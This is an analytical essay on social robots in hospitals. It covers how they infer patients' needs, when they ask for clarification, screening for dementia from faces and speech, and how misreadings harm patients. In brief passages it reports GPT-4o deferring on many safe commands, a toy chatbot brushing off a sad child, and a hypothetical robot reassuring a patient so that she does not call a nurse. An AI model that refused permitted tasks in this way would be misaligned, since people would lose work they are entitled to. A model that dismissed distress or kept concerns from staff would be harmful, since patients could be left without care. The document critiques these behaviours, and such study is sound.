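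The 47% describes a small classifier from 2024 and is weak evidence about current robots. A low fallback rate would not prove that a robot understands people. In *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, a Belgian chatbot replied "I don't understand" in only 4.0% of its answers on average, but only 53.0% of its answers were correct, so most of its errors looked like ordinary answers.

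### "I want to go home"

A patient with mild dementia might say "I want to go home" while moving about restlessly and holding her abdomen. A classifier that receives only her words would probably register a request for discharge. Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of distress among people with dementia in an acute hospital in *I want to get out … I've got a child at home*.

Probabilistic goal inference uses behaviour as well as words. The software starts with a list of possible needs and gives each one a prior, its probability before the robot has observed anything. It then estimates a likelihood for each need, meaning how probable the observed behaviour would be if the patient had that need. Bayes' rule combines the two:

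P(need | behaviour) = P(need) × P(behaviour | need) / P(behaviour)

The denominator is the sum of the products for all the needs on the list, so the resulting probabilities, called posteriors, add up to 1. The priors and likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| What she needs | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Pain relief | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
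| Help with disorientation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| The toilet | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.27, so the posterior for pain is 0.12 / 0.27, or about 0.44. After the observation, pain replaces disorientation as the most probable need. But this best guess is still more likely to be wrong than right, and a robot with a 30% threshold would act on it anyway.

Suppose she then gets up and walks towards the bathroom. The likelihood of this is 0.8 if she needs the toilet, 0.2 if she is disoriented and 0.1 for each of the other needs. Repeating the calculation raises the probability that she needs the toilet from 0.15 to 0.51. This assumes that, for a given need, her earlier restlessness doesn't affect how likely she is to walk there. In reality the two tend to go together, and software that treats them as independent evidence becomes too confident.

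The method makes its assumptions visible, so people can check them, but they may still be wrong. If the likelihood of this behaviour in a patient with pain were 0.3 instead of 0.6, disorientation would be the best guess, at 0.38 against 0.29 for pain. Few wards would have good enough data to tell whether 0.3 or 0.6 is more accurate. The calculation also assumes that she has exactly one of the four needs, although she could be disoriented and in pain, or in pain because she cannot empty her bladder. If her real need is missing from the list, the formula divides all the probability among the wrong needs. Developers could add a reading of her face as further evidence, but errors in that reading would also affect the result.

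### Leaving the interpretation to a language model

With a language model, developers don't need to write a list of intents or a table of likelihoods. The robot's software transcribes what the patient says and puts it into a prompt, along with any other information it has, such as the earlier conversation, the time of day or a description of the camera image. The model then writes an interpretation or replies directly. For the woman holding her abdomen, it might suggest constipation, which nobody had put on the list. It might instead write a warm, fluent reply about seeing her family soon and miss the problem.

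Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, compared two versions of the ARI robot at a geriatric day hospital in Paris. Ten patients talked to a version that relied mainly on rules and stored responses, and 18 others talked to a version with Vicuna-13B, a fairly small language model. The share of exchanges in which the robot failed to understand fell from 47.2% to 17%, and the share in which patients got a relevant answer rose from 25% to 74.5%. The researchers had also improved other parts of the robot, and the two groups were made up of different people, so the language model may not account for all of the improvement.

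The newer version still gave an unrelated, incoherent or socially inappropriate reply in 14.9% of exchanges. Blavette and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks the time of an appointment and is told the hospital's opening hours. A patient who doesn't notice the mismatch may leave with the wrong information, whereas "I don't understand" at least shows that something went wrong. In another 14.9% of exchanges, an answer broke off partway, which never happened with the older version.

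Free text also has no score that the robot could compare with a threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by turning the interpretation into a multiple-choice question. Its system, KnowNo, first has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds "E) an option not listed here". It then asks the model which option is correct and records the probability it assigns to each letter. These probabilities can be badly wrong. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured D and E over A and B for reasons unrelated to the task. KnowNo therefore checks the probabilities against past cases before using them.

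### Keeping every plausible reading

This check uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single best guess with a set of readings. It works with any model that gives each reading a score:

1. Developers collect past cases in which they know what the person wanted.
2. For each case, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct reading. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
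3. They sort the scores from low to high and choose an acceptable error rate, α. With n cases, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new person, the software keeps every reading whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.80, the software keeps every reading with a probability of at least 0.20. For the woman who wants to go home, it keeps pain (0.44) and disorientation (0.30) and drops the toilet and discharge. The robot acts without asking only if a single reading remains, so here it asks.

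den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, use the size of the set to choose among three responses. If the set contains one intent, the system acts. If it contains a few, the system asks a question that names them, and if it contains many, the system asks the person to rephrase or hands over to a human. The researchers advise offering at most seven options. Seven spoken options would be far too many for most patients with dementia, who might manage two.

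The method guarantees that, at an error rate of 10%, the set contains the correct reading at least 90% of the time, even if the model's own probabilities are poor. A poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues tested this in an office kitchen, where a robot received ambiguous instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. They aimed for a correct plan in 85% of trials. KnowNo reached 87%, compared with 62% for a version that never asked, but it needed help in 67% of trials. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5 and repeated the test without the physical robot, the success rate held, but the system asked for help 86% of the time. A robot that asked nurses this often would save them little work, though these rates may overstate how often a robot would have to ask on a ward,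 because the test instructions were ambiguous by design.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each patient. Suppose the 90th score in the example had been 0.60. The software would keep only readings with a probability of at least 0.40, which would leave only pain. The robot would act on a guess that is more likely wrong than right, and the average could still be 90% because the model was nearly always right about easier patients. Den Hengst and colleagues describe an adaptive version that reduces this problem. It adds up the probabilities from the highest down until they reach a total chosen from past cases. If that total were 0.85, the set would contain pain, disorientation and the toilet, and the robot would ask.

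A more serious weakness is that new patients must resemble the past cases. Suppose developers collect their cases on a surgical ward where few patients have dementia and "I want to go home" is nearly always a request for discharge. If a hospital then moves the robot to a dementia ward, discharge may be the only reading left in the set, and the robot will act on it without asking. The share of sets that contain the correct reading could fall far below 90%, and the robot's output would not show it. Blavette and colleagues excluded people with severe cognitive impairment, so cases from their study would not prevent this on a ward for severe dementia.

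Developers also need to know what each person in the past cases wanted. Ren and colleagues suggest that people could state their true intentions while the robot collects its data, and their guarantee assumes that people answer the robot's questions faithfully. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to do either. Nurses could instead record what settled her, such as a painkiller or a trip to the toilet, but she might have settled without it.

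### Checking a request and asking staff

A robot can understand a request perfectly and still need to ask a question before acting on it. If a patient asks for water, for example, the robot has to know whether she is due for an operation and must not drink. SafeGate, a system by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, checks each command before the robot plans any movement. A language model lists possible hazards arising from the task, the surroundings and the person, along with any important facts that are missing. Fixed rules then lead to one of three outcomes:

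- **Reject**, if the command involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
- **Defer**, if a critical fact is missing, if the system cannot tell whether a severe hazard is preventable, or if it has no safety rule for a hazard. It usually asks a person for the missing information.
- **Authorise**, if none of these conditions applies. The robot then works under a set of safety conditions and stops if it breaks one.

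In a test on 230 synthetic tasks, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones, but deferred on only 28.3% of the ambiguous ones. Obi and colleagues' benchmark treats a request for more information as the correct response to an ambiguous command, though they argue that SafeGate could resolve the rest by reasoning. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, deferred on 91.3% of the ambiguous commands when it judged them on its own, but also on 48.2% of the safe ones. SafeGate therefore avoids needless questions partly by failing to ask necessary ones. The tests did not involve patients, and a check for hazards might miss a misreading that leads to an action that isn't dangerous in itself, such as playing soothing music to a patient in pain.

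A robot can also ask someone other than the patient. *Towards Using Social HRI for Improving Children's Healthcare Experiences* (Foster and Petrick, 2020) describes a planned NAO robot to support children during painful procedures in emergency departments. Its planning software would treat asking a question as an action that gives the robot information but changes nothing in the room.

Two years later, Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues described a working prototype in *A Socially Assistive Robot using Automated Planning in a Paediatric Clinical Setting* (2022). The planner prepares a plan with branches that depend on how anxious the child is. The robot might lead a breathing exercise with a calm child and try a stronger distraction with an anxious one. A camera can help estimate anxiety from facial expression, gaze and head movement, but children may wear masks and staff may block the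 view. The team therefore built a web page where a member of staff or a researcher can enter the child's anxiety or confirm the software's estimate. The robot relied on this human answer while the team was still working on a model to predict anxiety.

A nurse placing a drip may not have a hand free to use a web page. If nobody responds within a set time, the prototype applies a default behaviour, usually filling in the missing message from context. This keeps the robot from stopping in the middle of a procedure, but it could then continue on an assumption about the child that nobody has confirmed. Staff would therefore need to see which values came from a person and which from a default.

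### Noticing a misunderstanding

If a robot could see from a patient's face that it had made a mistake, it could ask fewer questions beforehand and correct itself afterwards. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* tested this with 40 people, each of whom had six conversations about recipes with a robot called Furhat. The researchers scripted the robot to make mistakes by interrupting, saying too much, saying too little or making irrelevant comments. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. The researchers used these judgements as ground truth, whereas earlier studies had relied on outside observers or assumed that people noticed every scripted error.

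The best model scored an AUROC of 0.48 at identifying these mistakes from video of the users, no better than guessing. The same approach reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the software could recognise confusion when people showed it. Seventeen human raters then watched 20 of the recipe exchanges without sound and judged 56% of them correctly. They would have got 70% by answering "no mistake" every time, because only six of the clips contained one. The participants had often noticed a mistake without showing it in a way others could see.

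Sound might have helped the raters, since people can also signal confusion through words or tone of voice. Participants may also have had less reason to react visibly because they had the button and the robot's mistakes had no serious consequences. A patient in pain might protest more clearly. Even so, a patient's unchanged expression is poor evidence that the robot understood her, just as it is poor evidence that she is comfortable.

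Asking her would be safer. *Differences in Interactions with a Conversational Agent*, a study of older people using a voice assistant, recommends that a device that has failed to understand should repeat what it heard and ask the user to say it again. This would expose errors in speech recognition but not in interpretation, because a robot that says "You want to go home" to the woman holding her abdomen has heard her correctly. The robot would also have to check the need it inferred, for example by asking whether her tummy hurts.

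### When asking does not work

A question helps more when the answer is more reliable. Suppose the robot asks the woman whether her tummy hurts, and she says "no". If people in pain say "no" to this question 5% of the time and people without pain say it 95% of the time, the probability of pain falls from 0.44 to 0.04. If dementia leads people in pain to say "no" 60% of the time, it falls only to 0.34. If she would say "no" to any question, it stays at 0.44. These rates are also invented, but the last case resembles one in *(In-)formal caregivers' and general practitioners' views on hospitalizations of people with dementia*. A general practitioner there says that one patient, if asked about heartburn, would probably have said "no" without knowing what it was.

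O'Brien, Beeke and colleagues (2020), in *When people living with dementia say 'no'*, report that people with dementia occupy a quarter of acute hospital beds in the UK. These patients may have trouble finding words, giving a coherent account or understanding others. According to *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, the same person may be competent in some matters and not in others, and this can change over time. A robot therefore cannot rely on one cognitive test to decide whether to trust a patient's answers.

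Delirium makes this variation faster. A patient may lose track of a question before the robot has finished it, or answer sensibly at noon but not in the evening. Even choosing between two options is hard, because she has to remember the first while listening to the second. By contrast, a person with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may know exactly what she wants but be unable to find the word, or say "yes" when she means "no". Letting her point at pictures may help, but repeating the question probably won't.

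Fear and politeness are harder to detect because they can produce clear, fluent answers. A patient may deny pain because she thinks admitting it will delay her discharge. Another may agree with whatever the robot suggests to avoid being difficult. Neutrally worded questions can reduce this, but the robot should also compare the answers with what it observes. If the first patient says she has no pain but keeps holding her abdomen, the contradiction is a reason to consider calling a nurse. Whether the robot should call depends on how much worse a missed need would be than an unnecessary call.

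A robot may also mistake refusal for inability. A patient who turns away without answering may not have heard the question, may not have understood it, or may want the robot to leave. If the software treats every silence as a failure of speech recognition, it will repeat the question, perhaps more loudly. *Steps to better understanding resistant behaviours*, from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, describes hospital staff who repeated instructions, raised their voices and kept attempting tasks that patients had already rejected. The study it summarises found that resistance is usually a reaction to how staff deliver care, not a feature of dementia itself. A robot that keeps asking could therefore agitate the patient and then report that agitation.

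For *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 care assistants and 20 family carers of people with advanced dementia. They found that knowing the person underpinned all the carers' other strategies for managing refusals. A daughter may know, for example, that her mother says "home" whenever she needs the toilet. A robot could store such facts if somebody told it, and they would improve its initial guesses about what a patient wants more than another camera would. It would still need to accept a refusal that it understood correctly. In its summary of the study by O'Brien and colleagues, NIHR stresses that no way of phrasing a request overrides a patient's right to refuse. After a clear "no", the robot should stop asking, and if it still suspects pain, it should tell a nurse.

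## How robot observations enter a prognosis

A robot's note that a patient seemed withdrawn can stay in her record, and a clinician who reads it weeks later may take it as a sign that she will recover slowly. That inference is reasonable only if patients who seem withdrawn to the robot recover more slowly than others. Researchers have mostly studied whether a robot can recognise a condition that the patient already has, rather than whether its observations predict recovery.

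### One observation, four uses

Clinicians could use the same observation, such as a flat voice or a low score on a memory test, for screening, diagnosis, monitoring or prognosis, but each use needs its own evidence.

| Use | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Who should have a full examination? | Sensitivity and specificity among people like those the robot will screen, most of whom do not have the condition |
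| Diagnosis | Which condition does this patient have now? | Comparison with a full clinical examination, in a group that includes patients with similar-looking conditions |
| Monitoring | Is this patient changing? | Repeated measurements of the same people, and knowledge of how much the scores vary when nothing has changed |
| Prognosis | How will this patient fare? | Forecasts on record before the outcome, and follow-up until the outcome is known |

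Evidence for a prognosis takes the longest to collect. To test whether a robot can forecast dementia, for example, researchers could start with people who have mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that still leaves them able to manage daily life. They would record the robot's forecasts, wait, probably for years, and then check the forecasts against who developed dementia. A study that examines everyone only once can't replace this follow-up, however accurate its results. The robot's forecasts should also be better than those based on what the clinic already knows, such as the patient's age.

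### Pepper gives a memory test

The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a 30-point test of orientation, memory, attention and language. In *Humanoid robots for psychological assessment in mild cognitive impairment*, a team in Messina randomly assigned 100 people with mild cognitive impairment to take the test with the robot Pepper or with a psychologist. Pepper ran the test by itself while a psychologist watched and recorded the answers on a separate tablet. The median score was 22.35 with Pepper and 19.9 with the psychologist, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

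The researchers conclude that the two methods are comparably accurate. But each patient took the test only one way, so the study cannot show whether Pepper and a psychologist would give the same patient the same score. Pepper's patients were also about four years younger, which could have raised their scores or hidden a tendency of the robot to score too low. The team chose a sample large enough to detect only a medium-to-large difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

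A gap of two and a half points can change whether a person is classed as having dementia. Bergamasco, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia*, counted cognitively impaired people who scored below 20 as having dementia, and the two medians from Messina lie on either side of that cutoff.

To measure agreement, researchers need to test the same people both ways, in random order and far enough apart that they forget the answers. *Detailed Analysis of Responses from Older Adults through Natural Speech* comes closer to this design. Its participants took the MMSE and answered the same 30 everyday questions from a human and from an AI agent, more than a month apart.

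The Messina study gives better evidence about how patients experienced the test. Only 10% of those tested by Pepper said they were frustrated, compared with 60% of those tested by a psychologist. In the Pepper group, 92% would gladly repeat the test, compared with 68% in the psychologist group. This could help with monitoring, which depends on patients coming back.

Pepper's software also includes a machine-learning model meant to forecast cognitive decline from test scores and clinical history. The model does not use the robot's reading of the patient's face. The researchers cite an accuracy of 86%, a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 91%, but these figures come from their own 2023 study. They did not follow the 100 patients to see who declined. They hope that patients' liking for Pepper will make it easier to collect more data for the model.

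### Psychiatrist, tablet or robot

Mlakar, Šafran and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health*, randomly assigned 106 psychiatric patients aged 10 to 19 to an interview with a psychiatrist, a chatbot on a tablet or the robot Pepper. All three asked the same ten questions, on topics such as mood, worries and coping. The patients learned only afterwards that an operator in another room had controlled Pepper.

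Four child psychiatrists, two of them still in training, then rated recordings of the interviews from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), with 4 meaning "unable to decide". The table gives their average ratings.

| What the experts rated | Psychiatrist | Tablet | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of psychosocial factors | 4.30 | 4.80 | 4.03 |
| Contribution to an accurate diagnosis | 4.52 | 4.42 | 4.29 |
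| Help in setting treatment goals | 4.56 | 4.55 | 4.14 |
| Help in choosing interventions | 4.59 | 4.45 | 4.14 |
| Suitability for monitoring progress | 5.11 | 5.19 | 4.54 |
| Usefulness in identifying high-risk patients | 5.26 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Value as a complement to the overall evaluation | 4.41 | 4.48 | 3.89 |
| Alignment with other assessment methods | 5.33 | 4.96 | 4.36 |

The robot had the lowest average on all eight questions, but only its difference from the psychiatrist in the last row was statistically significant. Mlakar and colleagues call the ratings generally favourable, but many are close to 4, so the experts were on average close to undecided. Only one expert rated each recording, and one of the four rated 51 of the 93, so the results depend heavily on that person's standards. The experts could also see who or what was asking the questions.

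The patients were already in treatment and most had a diagnosis, but the study did not test whether the experts could identify it from the recordings. It also did not track how the patients fared afterward. Pepper did not assess the patients itself, so the ratings concern what a psychiatrist can learn from watching a robot's interview.

Patients were most satisfied with how the psychiatrist communicated (3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the robot and 3.01 for the tablet). Patients in Messina had preferred the robot. People may be more comfortable with a robot during a test they are afraid of failing than during a conversation about their feelings, but the two groups also differed in age by about 60 years.

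### Dementia scores from daily conversation

A robot that talks with someone every day might notice a decline without giving a formal test. Dementia care professionals in *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* suggested that such a robot could detect early signs in a person's language and alert the caregiver.

Yoshii, Kimura and colleagues (2023), in *Screening of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Conversations With Humanoid Robots*, had the robot Pepper talk with 94 older people in Japan, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. The robot asked about their health, their sleep and the previous day's meals, while a hidden operator chose its replies. Software then analysed features of the voice, such as response time and small irregularities in pitch, and classified 68.1% of the people correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

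The same kind of analysis reached 66.0% on recordings of these people answering MMSE questions. That figure comes from analyzing their voices during part of the test, not from the test score that clinicians use, so it doesn't support Yoshii and colleagues' conclusion that chatting with the robot is as accurate as the MMSE. The people with MCI were also more than three years older on average, and voices change with age.

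In *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition*, Perumandla, Bae and colleagues (2025) combined five measures of speech, including grammar and staying on topic, into one score. In recordings of people talking with a clinician, the score had a correlation of −0.55 with the MMSE, accounting for about 30% of the variation in test results. This may overstate the relationship, because the researchers had trained some of the measures on parts of the same set of recordings. The score could not distinguish moderate from severe impairment.

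They then applied it to people with dementia who were talking with a robot. The average rose from 0.46 to 0.55, about one and a half standard deviations toward greater impairment. These people had no MMSE scores, so they may have been more impaired, or people may speak differently to a robot. If they do, a patient whose conversations moved from a clinician to a robot would suddenly seem to decline, even if their condition had not changed.

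*An Interactive Monitoring Robot for Dementia Mitigation via Daily Conversations* (Numao and Kawamura, 2025) describes a system that asks the questions of the HDS-R, a dementia screening test, during ordinary chat and scores the answers. A total below 21 out of 30 suggests possible dementia. In scripted tests, the system sometimes gave away the correct answer when the user asked for a hint, which could raise the score. When a user answered a subtraction question with "93 or 92?", it marked the answer wrong without asking which number the user meant. A person had to review such conversations to decide whether the result was valid.

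*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a 2026 review of 40 studies, found that speech recognition was the most common technical problem. Recognition errors also affect assessment, because software measures grammar and word choice from a transcript, where the robot's mistakes can look like the patient's. The review mentions language from robot-led conversations only as a proposed signal for monitoring.

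### Dementia in the face

Bergamasco and colleagues filmed 64 people during about eight minutes of pictures and sounds chosen to evoke emotions. Of these, 28 were healthy, 26 had mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 10 had dementia. Software estimated valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is) in every frame, and a classifier used the changes over time to sort people into groups. It distinguished healthy people from those with MCI with 76.0% accuracy, and from those with dementia with 73.6% accuracy.

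The accuracy for dementia is no better than a program would achieve by calling everyone healthy. Such a program would be right 73.7% of the time, because 28 of the 38 people in that comparison were healthy. The accuracy for MCI is well above the 52% that such a program would score, but the healthy people were about nine years younger than those with MCI. The emotion software was also trained on AffectNet, and in Wang's tests, models trained on that collection often mistook older people's resting faces for sad or angry ones. The slightly lower valence that Bergamasco and colleagues found in the patients may therefore partly reflect their age.

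Earlier studies surveyed in the same paper report accuracies from 66% to 92.56%. The highest figure comes from still photographs, and Zheng, Bouazizi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods* that such software may learn to recognise the institution where a photograph was taken rather than the disease. Their own system, which used videos of interviews, detected dementia with 66% to 79% accuracy, depending on which facial features it analysed.

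The largest of these studies had less encouraging results. In *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2022) filmed 493 people looking at pictures on a tablet. The emotions in their faces distinguished people with cognitive impairment from people without it with an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.669 for age alone. A richer set of facial features reached 0.657, and combining these features with age gave 0.677, so they added little to age alone.

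Jiang and colleagues tried to sort 232 clinic patients into five diagnostic groups by their facial emotions. The software was right for 27.6% of them. Always answering "Alzheimer's dementia", the most common diagnosis, would have been right for 32%.

### Disease or sadness

Bergamasco and colleagues' survey includes a study by Chu and colleagues that used video and speech from 95 people to distinguish MCI from dementia. Accuracy was 76% but rose to 88% when the researchers excluded people with depression and anxiety, which suggests that these conditions change some of the same signals as cognitive decline. Yoshii and colleagues likewise excluded people with major depression. A hospital cannot exclude these patients, and many of them are the ones whose quietness most needs explaining.

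The slack expression that Jiang and colleagues mention in dementia with Lewy bodies can look like depression, as can the mask-like face of Parkinson's disease. In their own study, people with cognitive impairment showed more expression than others, and more of it was negative. A still face may therefore be evidence for one form of dementia and against another. Speech is also ambiguous. *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* describes a study in which older people with depression spoke much less during the day than others. Depression can also impair thinking, and a patient may have both depression and dementia.

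A better camera would not help a clinician tell dementia from depression if reduced expression is equally common in both. Suppose it occurs in 60% of patients with each condition. By Bayes' rule, observing it makes both conditions more likely but does not change the ratio of their probabilities. The clinician needs evidence that differs between the two, such as when the changes began or whether the patient's thinking improves after treatment for depression.

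*Speech Quality Feature Analysis for Classification of Depression and Dementia Patients* reports an attempt to distinguish the two conditions by voice. The researchers point out that most earlier studies had compared patients only with healthy people, which can show that software detects a disorder but not that it can identify which one.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a robot screens 1,000 hospital patients for a condition that 50 of them have. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it wrongly flags 95 of the 950 patients without the condition. Of its 135 flags, 40 are right:

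positive predictive value = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

A flag still raises the probability of the condition from 5% to about 30%. That may justify an examination, but not an entry such as "cognitively impaired" in the record, because that entry would be wrong for about 70% of flagged patients.

Studies often make a detector look more useful than this because they recruit as many patients as healthy people. If 500 of the 1,000 had the condition, the same robot would flag 400 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 89% of its flags would be right.

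The figures in the example are realistic. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* lists a GPT-4-based system that screens transcripts for MCI with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 83%, measured on 52 cases. If 5% of patients had MCI, about 19% of those it flagged would have the condition. *Identifying neurocognitive disorder using vector representation of free conversation* reports a higher sensitivity (88.1%) and specificity (91.6%) for detecting dementia from conversations without a robot. If 5% of patients had dementia, about 36% of those flagged would have it.

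If the robot screened patients daily and its errors were independent from one day to the next, 65% of the patients without the condition would get at least one false flag within ten days (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice many errors would repeat, because a face that droops after a stroke looks much the same the next day. The robot would then wrongly flag fewer patients, but it would flag the same ones repeatedly. A clinician could easily mistake ten such flags for ten independent pieces of evidence.

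### From detection to forecast

Forecasting a disease is harder than detecting it, even with much better data than a robot collects. Bergamasco and colleagues cite a review of machine learning on brain images, which found acceptable accuracy in distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Performance was worse at predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) would develop the disease. A few minutes of video or conversation are unlikely to support better predictions, though researchers would have to follow patients over time to find out.

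Robots can stay with people long enough to test a forecast about them. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis who lived with such a robot for 18 months. The robot was meant to provide psychological support, and five people are far too few for such a test, but a larger study could record forecasts over a similar period.

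### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even long follow-up can give the wrong answer if the forecast affects treatment. Suppose a robot sees a stroke patient's still face and records her as "unmotivated". The physiotherapists are short of time and give some of her sessions to patients who seem keener. She recovers less, so the record appears to show that the robot was right.

Imagine 200 patients with identical prospects: 70% will walk independently after three months with full rehabilitation, and 50% with reduced rehabilitation. The robot labels 100 of them unmotivated because their faces move little, which in this example is unrelated to how well they can recover. Staff reduce these patients' rehabilitation. After three months, 50 of them can walk independently, compared with 70 of the other 100, who received full rehabilitation.

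If the robot had forecast a 50% chance for the first group and 70% for the second, its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of about 0.60, which is better than guessing. Yet the label contained no information about the patients' prospects. The reduced therapy caused the whole difference and prevented 20 people from walking.

If developers then train a new model on these records, it will learn that still faces predict poor recovery. More records from the same ward would only strengthen the error. Doctors can face the same problem without software. If they withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect her never to wake up, she dies, and nobody learns whether she would have woken.

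A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a robot warns that a patient is likely to fall and a nurse therefore stays close to him, he may not fall. A simple count of correct forecasts would then record a useful warning as a false alarm.

Researchers therefore need to know what treatment each patient received and whether the forecast influenced it. The robot studies described above did not measure this. The clearest test is to withhold the forecasts from staff while they treat patients as usual. In the stroke example, all 200 patients would then receive full rehabilitation and about 70% of each group would walk, which would show that the label had no predictive value.

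## What follows when a misreading is acted on

A wrong reading becomes dangerous only when the robot replies to the patient, a nurse changes her round or a doctor revises a plan because of it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide the route from a medical AI's error to a patient's injury into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, a wrong output, how people handle the output, the decision they make, and the harm. People can stop the error at any stage before the last.

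One example comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model for clinical advice. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and clinicians let 67 of these recommendations into the final notes. The reviewers also judged that an existing risk had been fully removed in 118 encounters. But a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events attributed to the tool.

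Nobody has followed a social robot's misreading through all five stages. The accounts of the five errors below are therefore inferred from how robots and wards work, and it is not known how often these errors happen.

### Pain or deterioration missed

The robot reads the woman lying still after her hip operation as "calm", but she may be in pain. If she is, she knows it immediately, and the error may last only minutes if she can reach the bell and is willing to use it. If she has delirium, she probably can't recognise the error, and somebody else has to notice that she has changed.

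How soon a nurse discovers a misreading depends partly on whether she changes her round because of it. Suppose she normally checks on the patient at 10 pm, 2 am and 6 am, and the robot wrongly reports "calm" at 10:30 pm. If she ignores the report, she could find the problem at 2 am. If she skips the 2 am visit because of it, the same mistake may leave the patient waiting until 6 am, four hours longer.

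If a patient was quiet because she was in pain, a painkiller given at 6 am will still work, but she has had a bad night and may refuse to stand up with the physiotherapist that morning. The delay is more serious if she was quiet because of an infection or a lack of oxygen, since treatment may then come too late to prevent lasting damage.

### Distress reported where there is none

A robot might also send a nurse to an old man who is only resting. This error is usually easy to correct, because the nurse sees him asleep, or he tells her he is fine. The visit takes a few minutes and may disturb his sleep.

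A misreading becomes harder to correct if someone treats the supposed distress. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that a false positive may have no consequence if staff catch it, or may lead to tests, referrals, treatment and anxiety. For example, a doctor who trusts the robot's alert might prescribe a sedative. The drug wears off, but an older patient who falls while drowsy may break a bone.

False alarms can also harm other patients. Twenty false alarms in a night, at four minutes each, would take 80 minutes of nursing time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. A nurse who has answered 19 false alarms may be slow to answer the next alarm, which could be real and come from a different bed. The hospital would probably record the slow response without ever connecting it to the earlier false alarms.

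### Refusal taken for confusion, or compliance for consent

If a robot mistakes a patient's refusal for confusion, she can notice the error at once, because the robot or a carer keeps explaining something she has already refused. But once confusion is on her record, staff may dismiss her next "no" as more of the same. A relative or a nurse who knows her well is more likely to be believed. Staff can delete the entry and apologise, but they can't undo a wash or an injection she did not want.

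The opposite error, recording consent that the patient did not give, is harder to notice. A patient with dementia says "yes" to every question, or holds out her arm because someone in uniform has reached for it, and the robot records that she agreed. Nothing seems to have gone wrong, so nobody has a reason to check. A nurse may assume that the robot explained the procedure, while the robot's designers assumed that a nurse would. The error may be discovered days later, when a daughter asks why her mother agreed, or it may never be discovered. The patient can stop partway through a walk she did not agree to, but a completed blood test cannot be undone, and deleting a video recording does not help if people have already watched it.

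### A comforting reply that stops a patient from calling

A patient tells the robot that she feels dreadful but does not want to bother anyone. The robot detects anxiety, perhaps correctly, and kindly tells her that she is doing well and should try to rest. She feels better. But because the robot belongs to the hospital, she may also believe that she has now told the staff, and so she does not ring for a nurse.

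If a patient reports a problem to the robot and it doesn't inform a nurse, staff are unlikely to notice, because they see no alert and hear no bell, just as when a patient is well. The patient might even give the robot a high satisfaction score. The error lasts until she gets worse, a visitor asks or a nurse comes by for another reason. The consequences are the same as for missed pain or deterioration, except that the patient had tried to report the problem. If the robot told her plainly whether it had informed a nurse, she would at least know whether she still had to call.

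The closest observation comes from a University of Cambridge study of young children with Gabbo, a toy that holds conversations using generative AI. According to the news agency UNB, when a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." Emily Goodacre, who co-wrote the study, warned that such replies could leave children without comfort or adult support. The child had named the feeling, so a better camera would not have helped. The toy responded badly, and a hospital robot that inferred emotions perfectly could fail in the same way.

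### A wrong impression passed on to staff

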